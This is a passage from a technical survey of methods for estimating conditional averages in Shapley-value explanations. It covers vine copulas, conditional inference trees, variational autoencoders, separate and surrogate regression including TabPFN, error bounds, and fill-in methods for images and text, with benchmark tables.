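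Aas, Nagler and colleagues tested both versions on ten skewed features with three strengths of dependence, using a random forest as the model. With 100 training rows, the vines had little advantage, and the flexible ones did worse than some older samplers when dependence was weak. With 10,000 rows, the reweighting version's MAE was about 20% of the best older sampler's when dependence was strong and about 50% when it was weak. The simulated distribution favoured the vines because it satisfies their simplifying assumption exactly. Reweighting took about ten times as long as the Gaussian copula, and sampling from the vines took up to 100 times as long. Version 1.0.8 of shapr does not include a vine sampler.

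### Conditional inference trees for mixed data

None of these samplers handles a feature such as occupation without first converting it into numbers. Redelmeier, Jullum and Aas (2020), in *Explaining predictive models with mixed features using Shapley values*, proposed a sampler based on decision trees, which can split on categories directly. It fits one tree for each subset S, with the known features as inputs and all the removed features together as the outcome:

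1. Test whether the removed features are independent of the known ones. If the test doesn't reject independence, stop.
2. Otherwise, choose the known feature with the strongest evidence of dependence, and split the rows into two groups by its value.
3. Repeat both steps within each group.

To explain an input, the software follows the input's known values down the tree to a final group, or leaf, and draws values for the removed features from the training rows there. The tree's splits determine which features those rows must match on and how closely. If none of the known features carries information about the removed ones, the tree never splits and the result is the marginal average. The method assumes that the removed features have the same distribution throughout a leaf. Smooth relationships violate this assumption because a tree can only approximate a slope with steps, and each step needs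 enough rows to pass the test.

Redelmeier and colleagues simulated categorical features by cutting correlated normal variables into categories, and used linear models with 1,000 training rows. With ten features of four categories each and a correlation of 0.9, the trees had an MAE of 0.071 and the marginal average 0.341. With no correlation, the marginal average was slightly better, 0.015 against 0.017, because the trees sometimes split on chance patterns. In a few purely categorical tests with weak dependence, the normal sampler's reported error was slightly lower than the trees', although Redelmeier and colleagues write that the trees beat the normal and row-weighting samplers in all the purely categorical tests.

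The results were more varied with two continuous and two categorical features:

| Correlation | Normal | Row weighting | Trees | Marginal average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.059 | 0.085 | 0.085 | 0.079 |
| 0.5 | 0.066 | 0.091 | 0.106 | 0.352 |
| 0.8 | 0.154 | 0.097 | 0.098 | 0.552 |
| 0.9 | 0.242 | 0.103 | 0.092 | 0.651 |

(All values are MAE.)

The normal sampler did best at moderate correlations, even though it treated columns of zeros and ones as normal variables. Redelmeier and colleagues expect the trees to do better with more categories. The trees were much faster, taking 0.08 seconds per prediction, compared with 0.76 for row weighting and 5.9 for the normal sampler. Both of the slower methods had to work with the extra columns of zeros and ones.

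If every feature is categorical and there are few categories, shapr can skip the trees and estimate each conditional probability by counting rows.

### One network for every subset

Fitting a separate tree for each subset takes 1,022 trees for 10 features and over a million for 20. *Variational Autoencoder with Arbitrary Conditioning* (Ivanov, Figurnov and Vetrov, 2018) introduced a neural model that learns the conditional distributions for all subsets at once.

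A variational autoencoder represents each row by a few unobserved numbers z, called latent variables. One network, the encoder, turns a row into a distribution for z, and another, the decoder, turns z back into a distribution for the features. To handle arbitrary subsets, the model has two encoders. Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2021), in *Using Shapley Values and Variational Autoencoders to Explain Predictive Models*, describe the training for Shapley values, which repeats these steps:

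1. Take a training row and hide a random set R of its features.
2. Compute a normal distribution for z from the whole row with the full encoder, and another from the visible features alone with the masked encoder.
3. Draw z from the full encoder's distribution. From z and the visible features, the decoder computes a normal distribution for each hidden continuous feature and a set of probabilities for each hidden categorical one.
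4. Adjust all three networks to increase

log p(x_R | z, x_S) − KL( full encoder ‖ masked encoder )

The first term is high when the decoder gives the true hidden values a high probability. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution q is from another distribution p:

KL(p ‖ q) = E_p[ log( p(X) / q(X) ) ]

The average is over draws from p. The divergence is zero if p and q are the same, and large if q gives a low density to values that are common under p. Subtracting it trains the masked encoder to produce the values of z that the whole row would produce.

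After training, the software uses only the masked encoder and the decoder. It draws z given the known features, then draws the removed features given z, and repeats this K times. The latent variables let simple normal distributions combine into complicated ones. In the earlier example with clusters around (−3, −3) and (3, 3), if x_1 = 0 is known, the decoder can put x_2 near 3 for half the draws of z and near −3 for the other half.

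The random masks determine which feature subsets the network becomes accurate on. If each feature is hidden with probability 1/2, only 2% of the masks for ten features leave one or nine visible, although those subsets have 39% of the weight in Kernel SHAP. Olsen and colleagues allow other mask distributions, and report that non-uniform masking made the method much more accurate in simulations with many features. They also found that the method beat row weighting, the normal and copula samplers, and the trees in a wide range of simulations with continuous and mixed features. Frye and colleagues had already used a related generative model, mainly to score features over whole data sets.

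The network's conditional distributions for different subsets may not be consistent with a single joint distribution, so they can contradict each other, as separate fits can. A network with many parameters is also likely to estimate these distributions poorly from a few hundred rows. Teams that already have an ordinary variational autoencoder may not need a special design, because Strauss and Oliva (2022), in *Posterior Matching for Arbitrary Conditioning*, developed a way to make such a model condition on any subset without changing it.

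### What a wrong distribution does to the answer

Gnasso studied how errors in the assumed distribution affect a global importance score, Ψ_j, which describes feature j's role across the whole population. For a subset S of known features, the expected squared gap between f(X) and v(S) measures how much of the model's output those features leave unexplained. Ψ_j is the Shapley-weighted average reduction in this gap when feature j becomes known.

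Let C* be the true copula, and C† the closest copula in the family that the analyst has assumed, such as the Gaussian one. Even with unlimited data, the estimate would tend towards the importance under C†. Gnasso proved that the resulting bias satisfies

| Ψ_j(C*) − Ψ_j(C†) | ≤ 2 C_0 √( 2 KL(C* ‖ C†) )

where C_0 = 2B(2B + L). Here B is the largest absolute output of the model, and L limits how much v(S) can change when the conditional distribution changes. The bias vanishes if the assumed family contains the truth. Because of the square root, the divergence has to fall to a quarter of its size to halve the bound.

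The bound is too loose to serve as an error estimate. For a model that returns probabilities, B and L can both be set to 1, which makes the bound 12√(2 KL). But no feature's importance can exceed 0.25, the largest possible variance of a number between 0 and 1. The bound is uninformative unless the divergence is below about 0.0002, roughly the divergence between a pair of normal features with a correlation of 0.02 and an independent pair.

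Gnasso used a simulation to better estimate the size of the bias. It drew two features from the Clayton copula described above and fitted a Gaussian copula to them. On average, the estimated importance was 0.11 too low for the first feature and 0.09 too high for the second. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true values in 80% and 88% of runs, respectively.

These intervals depend on a correction for random sampling. As with MSE_v, a limited number of draws inflates the squared gap. Gnasso splits the draws into two halves, computes separate averages a and b, and replaces the square with

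( f(x) − a )( f(x) − b )

The errors in a and b are independent and average to zero, so the product is correct on average. Suppose the true gap is 0.5 and the outputs have a standard deviation of 1 given the known features. With 20 draws, the ordinary square averages 0.30, while the product averages 0.25, which is correct. The method also splits the training rows into three parts and evaluates each part with a copula fitted to the other two.

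With 500 rows and five independent normal features, the 95% intervals contained the true importance in 91% to 96% of runs. This is close to the nominal rate, but independent normal features are the easiest case for a sampler that assumes a Gaussian copula. With two features correlated at 0.9, coverage was much lower, and it got worse with more data. For the first of the two, it fell from 76% with 500 rows to 46% with 2,000. The estimated standard error halved, but the actual spread of the estimates hardly changed.

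Gnasso attributes this to the difficulty of conditioning on nearly identical features. The small number of feature orders may be a simpler explanation. The method uses 30 random orders, and in this simulation the first feature reduces the squared gap by 8.41 if it comes before its partner and by 0.76 if it comes after. If all rows within each of the three parts share the same 30 orders, as the estimator's formula implies, the random choice of orders alone gives the estimates a standard deviation of about 0.40, however many rows there are. The observed standard deviation with 2,000 rows was 0.46. If this explanation is right, using more orders would reduce the spread. Gnasso recommends scoring such features as a group or using a bootstrap, which estimates the spread by resampling the data.

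Even accurate intervals of this kind apply only to global importance, so a bank could not use one in explaining a single applicant's prediction. The shapr package reports a standard deviation for each Shapley value of a single prediction, but it covers only the error from sampling subsets, not the error from a wrong conditional distribution.

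## Predicting the conditional average by regression

A sampler estimates the full conditional distribution of the removed features, but the Shapley formula uses only the model's average output over that distribution. If ten features are known and ten are removed, the sampler has to capture how the ten removed features vary together just to compute that average. Regression predicts the average directly from the known features.

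This works because v(S) is the guess at f(x) with the smallest expected squared error, the same property that justifies MSE_v. In the two-feature example from the start, the model returns 1 in 80% of the cases with x_1 = 1, and 0 in the rest. If an analyst makes the same guess c for all of them, the expected squared error is

0.8(1 − c)² + 0.2c²

The expected squared error is smallest at c = 0.8, the conditional average. On real data we don't know the 80%, but we can estimate the conditional average with a least-squares regression of f(x) on x_1, because it fits the function of x_1 with the smallest squared error.

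The regression predicts f(x), whereas a model retrained without the removed features predicts the real outcome. An analyst can therefore also train the regression on rows whose outcome is unknown, such as loans that are still running.

### One regression for each subset

Separate regression fits a different model for each subset:

1. Run f once on every training row and store the outputs.
2. For a subset S, keep only the columns of the known features, and fit a regression g_S that predicts the stored outputs from them.
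3. Repeat step 2 for every subset except the empty and full sets.
4. To explain an input x, evaluate each g_S at x_S and enter the results in the Shapley formula as v(S).

Step 3 requires 2^M − 2 regressions, which is 254 for eight features and 16,382 for 14, but the method rarely has to run f. In a 2023 comparison, Olsen and colleagues explained 250 predictions of a model with eight features. A sampler with 250 draws per subset ran f 15,875,000 times, while the regressions needed only f's outputs for the 1,000 training rows.

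Most of the computation then happens before anyone asks for an explanation. In one simulation, where f was slow to run, the sampler that assumes normally distributed features took about nine seconds of processor time per explanation. Projection pursuit regression, which adds up smooth curves that each depend on a weighted sum of the features, took under two minutes to fit and less than a second to explain all 250 predictions. A bank could fit such regressions while developing its credit model and then explain each decision immediately.

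The drawback is that the regressions are specific to one f. If the bank updates its credit model, it has to fit them all again, whereas a sampler remains valid because it describes only the features. Each regression is also fitted from scratch, as Jullum and colleagues point out in their description of shapr, even though predicting f from age and income is similar to predicting it from age, income and debts.

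### One regression for all subsets

Surrogate regression fits a single model g that covers every subset. Most regression models need inputs of a fixed length, so the analyst replaces each removed feature with a zero and adds one indicator per feature, which is 1 if the feature is removed. With three features, a training row x = (x_1, x_2, x_3) becomes six rows:

| Known features | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Removed 1 | Removed 2 | Removed 3 | Target |
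|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x_1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | f(x) |
| 2 | 0 | x_2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | f(x) |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | x_3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | f(x) |
| 1 and 2 | x_1 | x_2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | f(x) |
| 1 and 3 | x_1 | 0 | x_3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | f(x) |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | x_2 | x_3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | f(x) |

Without the indicators, g would receive the same debt value for an applicant with no debts as for one whose debts are hidden. All six rows have the same target because f always ran on the complete row. When several training rows share known values, g learns the average of their targets.

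Similar subsets can now share information, but g has to be flexible enough to use the same feature differently in different subsets. Suppose f(x) = x_2, where x_1 and x_2 are standard normal with a correlation of 0.8 and x_3 is independent of both. The coefficient of x_1 should be 0.8 when x_2 is removed, because x_1 is then the only feature that helps predict x_2, and 0 when x_2 is known. Separate linear regressions for each subset give both values. A linear surrogate has only one coefficient for x_1, and fitting it to the six kinds of row gives 0.57, which is wrong for every subset that contains x_1. A decision tree can avoid this error by splitting on the indicator for x_2 before it uses x_1.

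The size of the enlarged table is another difficulty, since each original row becomes 2^M − 2 rows. A thousand training rows become 254,000 with 8 features and about 65.5 million with 16. For the Adult income data, with 30,000 rows and 14 features, the table would have 491 million rows, and the methods that build it in full ran out of memory.

Neural networks don't need the table, because they learn from small batches and can hide features at random during training. Frye and colleagues introduced this method, marking hidden features with a value that never occurs in the data, such as −1 when all real values are positive. *FastSHAP* (2021) used such a network as its default value function, and *Conditional expectation network for SHAP* (2023) also used one network for all subsets. Taufiq and colleagues used this approach to estimate conditional averages that they could not derive analytically.

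Olsen and colleagues used zeros with indicators, made every subset equally likely, and gave the network each row twice, once with a random subset hidden and once with its complement hidden. Their network was more accurate than the earlier design in most of their simulations. But they also changed the architecture and the training settings, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped.

### Why the regression should resemble the model

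A regression has to learn every jump and bend in the model f, whereas a sampler reproduces them by running f itself. The difficulty of learning them depends on the subset as well as on f.

Suppose f returns 1 when x_1 is positive and 0 otherwise, and the two features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9. If only x_1 is known, v({1}) equals f and jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. If only x_2 is known, v({2}) is the probability that x_1 is positive. Averaging over x_1 removes the jump, so v({2}) rises smoothly from 50% at x_2 = 0 to 85% at x_2 = 0.5 and 98% at x_2 = 1.

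The best straight line for v({1}) is 0.5 + 0.4x_1. At x_1 = 0.1 it gives 0.54, where the true value is 1. At x_1 = 2 it gives 1.3, which is higher than any output of the model, whereas an average of sampled outputs always stays within the model's range. A decision tree would fit v({1}) with one split. But when f is linear and the features are normal, v(S) is linear for every subset, so a straight line fits it better than a tree.

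In the 2023 simulations, the most accurate regressions tended to have the same form as f. Linear regression was among the best methods when f was linear and the features depended on each other, but its accuracy dropped when f included products of features. Generalized additive models, which add up one smooth curve per feature, did well until f contained interactions, which they cannot represent. When f was a random forest, boosted trees did better than projection pursuit regression. Olsen and colleagues call the effect of matching the form of f minuscule in these last simulations, but it was large on real data.

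### Replacing training with context

Separate regression was usually the more accurate form in the 2023 study. Its main limitation was training time, which ruled out slow but powerful models when there were thousands of subsets to fit. TabPFN, a neural network for tabular data, removes the training step.

TabPFN receives the training rows, their targets and the new rows together, and returns its predictions in a single pass. It learned to do this beforehand, on more than 100 million synthetic data sets, and its parameters stay fixed when it predicts. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), the report on a later version, describes making such data by drawing a random graph of causes and effects, filling the starting nodes with noise, computing the other nodes from their causes, and picking some nodes as features and one as the target. After training on many kinds of relationship, the network can infer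 from the rows it receives which kind is likely to hold. Machine-learning researchers call this in-context learning.

For Shapley values, the analyst supplies the columns in S as features and the stored outputs f(x) as targets. To switch to another subset, the analyst only has to supply different columns. Rundel, Kobialka and colleagues had already used in-context learning to avoid retraining in *Interpretable Machine Learning for TabPFN* (2024), but only to explain TabPFN's own predictions. Olsen and Christensen applied it to predictions from any model.

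Olsen and Christensen tested TabPFN version 2, the default version 2.5, and a variant of 2.5 also trained on real data. TabPFN normally averages eight passes, which its developers call estimators, each with slightly altered inputs. Olsen and Christensen also tried just one pass.

The simulation repeated the hardest setting from 2023, with eight normal features and a model that combined curves and interactions. As in 2023, the samplers that correctly assumed normal or nearly normal features were the most accurate. TabPFN was the most accurate regression method, both with separate contexts and as a surrogate. At correlations of 0.5 and 0.9, it was also more accurate than the conditional inference trees and the variational autoencoder. Using one estimator instead of eight cut the total time from 210 to 64 seconds with no meaningful loss of accuracy.

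### Results on five real data sets

Olsen and Christensen reused the data, train–test splits and predictive models from the 2023 comparison, so the scores in the two studies are directly comparable. The model f was a projection pursuit regression for both versions of the abalone data, a random forest of 500 trees for wine quality, and CatBoost, a boosted tree ensemble, for Adult. For diabetes, the 2023 preprint lists principal component regression and the 2026 paper lists partial least squares, both of which are linear in the features.

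The table gives MSE_v, so lower is better. "Separate" and "surrogate" refer to the two forms of regression.

| Method | Abalone, continuous | Abalone, all | Diabetes | Wine | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal average | 8.679 | 9.144 | 0.196 | 0.145 | 0.041 |
| Row weighting | 1.540 | – | 0.143 | 0.088 | – |
| Gaussian copula | 1.223 | – | 0.127 | 0.107 | – |
| Variational autoencoder | 1.182 | 1.180 | 0.128 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
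| Linear, separate | 1.684 | 1.581 | 0.126 | 0.146 | 0.043 |
| Projection pursuit, separate | 1.169 | 1.185 | 0.126 | 0.129 | 0.032 |
| Random forest, separate | 1.239 | 1.259 | 0.143 | 0.071 | 0.027 |
| CatBoost, separate | 1.190 | 1.213 | 0.135 | 0.082 | 0.026 |
| TabPFN, separate | 1.135–1.138 | 1.142–1.148 | 0.125–0.126 | 0.129–0.145 | 0.029–0.030 |
| Linear, surrogate | 2.912 | 2.770 | 0.165 | 0.162 | – |
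| Random forest, surrogate | 1.281 | 1.311 | 0.143 | 0.085 | – |
| Neural network, surrogate | 1.169 | 1.192 | 0.135 | 0.130 | 0.045 |

(The ranges for TabPFN cover three versions, each with one and eight estimators. The neural network is the 2023 design with indicators.)

The abalone measurements are strongly correlated, at 0.89 on average, and ignoring this is by far the worst choice in the table. TabPFN has the best scores on both versions of the data. On the continuous version, it improves on the autoencoder by about 0.05, after the autoencoder had already achieved about 99% of the improvement over the marginal average. That gain may still be a large part of the autoencoder's remaining error, since much of its score of 1.182 is variation that no method can remove. About 0.005 of the gain probably comes from the autoencoder's use of 250 random draws per subset.

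For diabetes, five of the methods in the table score between 0.125 and 0.128. One of them is plain linear regression, which took 1.9 seconds. Its score makes sense because f is linear and most of the features look roughly normal. With only 110 test rows, the differences among these five mean little.

The Wine data are the clear exception to Olsen and Christensen's statement that TabPFN is only marginally worse where it is not the best method. Its six configurations scored between 0.129 and 0.145, compared with 0.071 for separate random forests, and the worst of them did no better than the marginal average. Row weighting and the autoencoder, which run f instead of approximating it, scored 0.088 and 0.093.

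Olsen and Christensen attribute the weak result to the jumps in the random forest's output, which a smooth regression fits poorly. This can't be the whole explanation, because the Adult model also consists of trees, and TabPFN scored 0.029 or 0.030 there, much closer to the best score of 0.026 than to the marginal average's 0.041.

The TabPFN variant with extra training on real data did best on Wine, with scores of 0.129 and 0.130 against 0.142 to 0.145 for the others. Its training data may have included some of the benchmark data. Olsen and Christensen expect any effect to be minor, because the variant would have learned to predict the real outcomes instead of the outputs of f. But a random forest's outputs resemble the outcomes it was fitted to, so having seen the data could have helped somewhat.

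### What the runtimes compare

TabPFN's speed advantage is harder to judge than its accuracy because the 2023 study reports CPU time, summed across all processor cores, while the 2026 study reports elapsed time on a graphics card (GPU).

| Method | Abalone, all | Wine | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder (CPU) | 11.8 hours | 6.2 hours | 5.5 days |
| Projection pursuit, separate (CPU) | 3.6 minutes | 25 minutes | 14.5 days |
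| Random forest, separate (CPU) | 2.5 hours | 9.4 hours | 98.6 days |
| CatBoost, separate (CPU) | 18 minutes | 1.7 hours | 35.4 days |
| TabPFN, separate, one estimator (GPU) | 1.2 minutes | 9 minutes | 11 hours |
| TabPFN, separate, eight estimators (GPU) | 4 minutes | 28 minutes | 3 days |

Olsen and Christensen compare TabPFN's three days on Adult with CatBoost's 35, but warn that CPU and GPU times are not directly comparable. The separate regressions are independent, so they can run in parallel. The server used for Adult in 2023 had 32 cores, and if the work divided perfectly among them, 35 days of CPU time would take a little over one day. TabPFN with one estimator would still be faster, at 11 hours, and it scored almost the same as with eight. On the full abalone data, projection pursuit regression took about as long on a laptop processor as TabPFN with eight estimators took on a graphics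 card.

The 2023 times also depend on the amount of tuning. Olsen and colleagues tuned most of the regressions by cross-validation, which compares settings on held-out rows, and found that default settings usually gave less accurate explanations. They did not tune the samplers in the simulations, and they acknowledge that this gave the tuned regressions an unfair advantage in accuracy. TabPFN ran without this tuning.

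### Why marking features as missing fails

Because TabPFN accepts missing values, an analyst could supply the complete training rows as context once, mark the removed features as missing in the row to be explained, and get a prediction for any subset. Olsen and Christensen call this the direct approach. It is easier than building a separate context for each subset, but it did badly in every version they tried. With the default version 2.5 and eight estimators, it scored 6.501 on the continuous abalone data, compared with 1.137 for separate contexts. It scored 0.449 on diabetes and 0.245 on Wine, both worse than the marginal average.

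They attribute this to the synthetic training data, which probably contained few tables with entire columns missing. The context doesn't help either, because its rows are complete and give no example of how to predict when a feature is missing.

They therefore tried adding such examples. For every subset, they sampled L training rows, marked the removed features as missing, and put all the rows into one context. TabPFN 2.5 accepts 50,000 rows within its built-in limits, so L was 50,000 / (2^M − 2) for M features. This gives about 197 rows per subset with eight features, but only three with 14. Using a separate context for each subset size allowed more examples per subset and worked better. With this change and eight estimators, the default version 2.5 scored 1.163 and 1.175 on the two abalone data sets, better than every method other than TabPFN with separate contexts. On diabetes and Wine,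 it did much worse than the best methods.

These surrogates were also much slower than separate regression. On Wine, the version with one context per subset size took more than two days, while separate regression took 29 minutes. Surrogate regression normally saves time because it replaces thousands of training runs with one. TabPFN has no training runs to replace, and each pass takes longer when the context holds 50,000 rows instead of Wine's 1,349.

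Olsen and Christensen suggest that larger contexts might bring the surrogate's accuracy close to that of separate regression. Three months after their paper was published, Prior Labs released TabPFN-3, which supports a million rows if there are at most 200 features. For the 14 features of Adult, a million rows would allow 61 per subset, while a separate regression can use all 30,000. To match the accuracy of separate regression, the surrogate would have to compensate for having fewer rows by sharing information between subsets.

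TabPFN-3 could also make the surrogate faster, because it can store and reuse its processed context. On a high-end graphics card, processing a million rows takes about 107 seconds per estimator, and each later prediction takes between 0.1 and 3 milliseconds. A surrogate with a single context could use the same stored copy for every subset, whereas separate regression would need a copy for each. TabPFN-3 also gives the network an explicit indicator for each missing value, much like the indicators in the table of masked rows. We don't yet know whether this fixes the direct approach, since the 2026 tests covered only the older versions. Olsen and Christensen propose training or fine-tuning such networks on tables with whole columns missing.

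### Choosing a method

Olsen and colleagues base their recommendations on what the analyst knows about the features. If the features are nearly independent, the marginal average is accurate and is the simplest choice. If the analyst knows the approximate shape of the joint distribution, a sampler that assumes this shape usually gives the most accurate Shapley values. They consider the Gaussian copula safer than the normal distribution.

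When the shape is unknown, they recommend either a flexible sampler, such as conditional inference trees or the variational autoencoder, or separate regression with a model of the same form as f. In simulations, the flexible samplers did better when dependence was weak or moderate, and separate regression caught up as dependence increased. This is probably because strong dependence leaves less uncertainty about the removed features, so the regression has less noise to average out. The amount of data hardly changed the ranking, except that the marginal average did relatively better with only 100 training rows.

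The choice between sampling and regression can depend as much on practical constraints as on accuracy. Sampling suits analysts who have several models of the same data to explain, because they can reuse the sampler and its draws for each one. Regression is better when f is slow to run, when there are many predictions to explain, or when users need explanations immediately. Separate linear regressions give rough values in seconds on small data sets.

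The 2026 results change this advice mainly for smooth models. For these models, TabPFN with separate contexts matched or beat every earlier method on the real data, and the analyst doesn't have to choose or tune a regression model. Updating f also takes much less computation, because the analyst only has to replace the stored outputs. For models built from trees, the earlier advice to use tree-based regressions still applies, and the Wine results make it more important.

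Ordinary regression does most of its computation during training and can then explain each prediction almost instantly. TabPFN has to process the context for every subset when someone asks for an explanation, unless the software stores 2^M − 2 processed contexts. A bank that needs to explain each decision immediately may therefore still prefer projection pursuit regression.

Both studies calculated v(S) for every subset to avoid sampling error in the comparison, so none of the five data sets has more than 14 features. With 30 features, separate regression would need over a billion fits or contexts. An analyst could sample a few thousand subsets, as Kernel SHAP does, and run a regression only for those. Olsen and colleagues suggest surrogate regression or the variational autoencoder for such data, but they expect both to become less accurate as the number of features grows.

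## Approximations for images and text

A small 224 × 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels. If each is a feature, the number of subsets has over 15,000 digits, so no method can go through them all. A 20-word sentence has only about a million subsets, but tens of thousands of words could fill the place of each word removed.

The usual way to shorten the calculation for an image is to score regions instead of pixels. *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* (2025) cuts each photograph into 14 segments, which leaves 16,384 subsets, few enough to compute exact Shapley values. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) uses 247 regions and 50,000 samples, which would take about 50 hours at the reported rate of 1,000 samples an hour.

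The software still has to fill in the removed regions, as it does with any groups of features. Pixels depend strongly on their neighbours. If two adjacent pixels have a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.95, knowing one reduces the standard deviation of the other by 69%. Ignoring this dependence is therefore a worse approximation for images than for most tables of data.

Grey patches and blanks are also unusual inputs. LIME removes image regions by painting them grey. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, ran LIME on 200 photographs with 500 altered versions of each. The classifier put about 20% of these 100,000 images into three of its 1,000 classes: jigsaw puzzle, maze and a mushroom called hen-of-the-woods. Many of the outputs reflected the grey shapes more than the photograph.

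### One feature at a time

The methods in this section descend from one that Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko published in 2008 for ordinary tables of data. It removes a single feature i and uses the marginal average of the classifier's probability for class c in place of the conditional one:

p(c | x without i) ≈ Σ p(x_i) p(c | x with x_i inserted)

The sum runs over the possible values of x_i, and p(x_i) is usually the value's frequency in the data.

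The score, called the weight of evidence, compares the odds before and after removal, where the odds are p/(1 − p):

WE_i = log₂ odds(c | x) − log₂ odds(c | x without i)

If removing a feature lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.5, the odds fall from 9:1 to 1:1 and the score is 3.17. A negative score means the feature was evidence against the class. The odds are infinite when the probability p is 1, so the method first replaces p with (pN + 1)/(N + K), where N is the number of training cases and K the number of classes.

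Zintgraf and colleagues applied the marginal version to photographs by replacing a patch with patches from the same position in other images. A patch of sky might be replaced with grass or part of a face. In their examples, this gave high scores to pixels that are easy to predict from the pixels around them.

### Conditioning a patch on its surroundings

Their own method, prediction difference analysis, draws the missing pixels from an estimated conditional distribution. Three assumptions make this feasible:

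- Pixels depend mainly on a small neighbourhood, so the method conditions on the pixels just around the gap and ignores the rest of the image.
- The relationship between a pixel and its neighbours is the same everywhere in the image, so one fitted distribution covers all positions.
- The pixels in a patch jointly follow a normal distribution, so the formulas for conditional means and covariances from the normal sampler apply.

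The second assumption helps most with the shortage of data. A 224 × 224 image contains 44,521 overlapping patches of 14 × 14 pixels, and all of them can help fit the same distribution. With three colour values per pixel, that distribution has about 173,000 variances and covariances. A separate distribution for each position would have only one patch per image to fit it.

The method removes whole windows, because a network should be fairly robust to the loss of one pixel. It works as follows:

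1. Choose a window of k × k pixels and a larger patch of l × l pixels that contains it.
2. Draw values for the window from the normal distribution, given the rest of the patch, and run the classifier on the completed image. Do this ten times and average the probabilities.
3. Calculate the weight of evidence and assign it to every pixel in the window.
4. Repeat for every possible position of the window, and average the scores that each pixel has received.

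With k = 10 and l = 14, the distribution for 100 missing pixels depends on only 96 known pixels. A 224 × 224 image has 46,225 window positions, so ten draws per position require 462,250 runs of the classifier. Zintgraf and colleagues saw no significant difference when they used more than ten draws. On a graphics card, their method took 20, 30 and 70 minutes per image for the networks AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG, respectively.

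The window size affects the resulting map. Removing single pixels unexpectedly had a measurable effect, but the pattern of pixels that counted for and against the class was hard to interpret. Very large windows gave blurred maps.

They also explained a logistic regression that distinguished brain scans of HIV patients from those of healthy people. Explaining one scan took about half an hour on an ordinary processor, with k = 3 and l = 7. The scans were aligned, so position was informative, which violated the second assumption. Dividing the volume into a 20 × 20 × 20 grid and also conditioning on the grid cell made the maps slightly easier to interpret.

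Their evidence that local conditioning improves explanations consists of example images in which the scores concentrate more on the object. They did not measure how close the draws came to the true conditional distribution. If a window hides a dog's eye, conditioning on only the surrounding fur would probably fill the window with more fur, whereas conditioning on the whole photograph would probably fill in an eye. Local conditioning therefore removes more information than exact conditioning would.

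### Filling image regions with a generative model

An inpainting network can use the whole visible image to fill a gap. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, used one that had been trained to complete photographs with missing regions. Their method, FIDO, also removes scattered regions together, but it searches for one informative set of pixels instead of scoring every subset:

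1. Give each pixel a probability of being kept, starting at 0.5.
2. Draw several random masks from these probabilities, and let the inpainter fill in the missing pixels.
3. Run the classifier, and adjust the probabilities so that the class score stays high while fewer original pixels remain.

After 300 rounds, which take about a minute per image on a graphics card, the probabilities serve as the explanation, though they are not Shapley values. The search needs a differentiable classifier, so it would not work for a decision tree.

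The opposite search looks for the smallest region whose removal lowers the class score. Chang and colleagues found that it highlighted more irrelevant pixels. They suspect this is because many changes to an image can raise the probability of one of the 999 other classes.

FIDO did better with the inpainter than with the average colour as the fill on one test, but worse on another. The first test crops the image to the highlighted region, enlarges it and checks whether the classifier still recognises the object, with better scores for smaller regions. FIDO scored −0.021 with the inpainter and 0.836 with the average colour, where lower is better. The second test was to draw a box around the object. FIDO was wrong for 57.0% of images with the inpainter and 53.1% with the average colour, while a fixed box in the centre was wrong for 46.9%. Chang and colleagues respond that boxes around whole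 objects are a poor standard because a classifier may need only a small part of an object.

Agarwal and Nguyen tested directly how well different fills remove an object. They cut the bird out of 1,000 photographs, filled the hole and ran a classifier:

| Fill | Birds still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| None (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| Blurred bird | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainted background | 8.9% |
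| Random noise | 4.4% |

Blurring clearly leaves much of the evidence in place. Noise gives low recognition, but that alone doesn't make it a good fill, because a bird-shaped area of noise is nothing like a real photograph.

They then put the inpainter into three existing attribution methods. For LIME, the error in locating objects fell from 28.05% to 26.55%. For a method that slides a patch across the image, the error fell from 41.9% to 38.95%. These gains are small, but the sliding-patch results also showed why a realistic fill helps. When the patch lay entirely outside the object's box, a grey patch changed the class probability by 0.09 on average, and an inpainted one by 0.04.

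The inpainter was much worse at the reverse task of filling in the background given only the bird. It produced feathers and beaks, because its training had not prepared it to generate a whole scene from one object. This is a serious limitation for Shapley values, which give about half their weight to subsets in which fewer than half the features are known.

An inpainter that returns one completed image doesn't give the classifier's average output over the possible completions. Suppose the visible part of a photograph is consistent with a dog in 60% of cases and a cat in 40%, and the classifier recognises both perfectly. The conditional average for "dog" is 0.6, but a single fill gives either 0 or 1.

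### Replacing words with likely alternatives

For text, the average is easier to compute because a language model assigns a probability to every possible word. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, and Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, independently proposed the same idea. They hide a word and ask BERT, a network trained to guess hidden words from the text on both sides, what could stand there. The classifier then runs on the sentence with each likely word, and BERT's probabilities weight the outputs:

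p(c | x without word i) = Σ p(w | other words) p(c | x with w in place i)

Deleting the word instead may leave a sentence that makes no sense. Harbecke and Alt give the example "It's a masterpiece.", which becomes "It's a ." If a classifier treats broken sentences as negative, almost any word deleted from that position will look like strong evidence for a positive review.

The difference can also go the other way. Take the film review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", which a classifier correctly labels as negative. Deleting "forced" hardly changes the output, since "condescending" is still there. Harbecke and Alt drew 100 replacements for "forced" from BERT. The 16 most frequent words account for 43 of the draws:

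| Replacement for "forced" | Draws | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| familiar | 9 | 1.00 |
| cold, low, old, quiet, yes | 11 | 1.00 |
| young | 2 | 0.99 |
| bold | 2 | 0.63 |
| ancient | 3 | 0.07 |
| warm, beautiful, nice, perfect, real, sweet, wonderful | 16 | below 0.01 |

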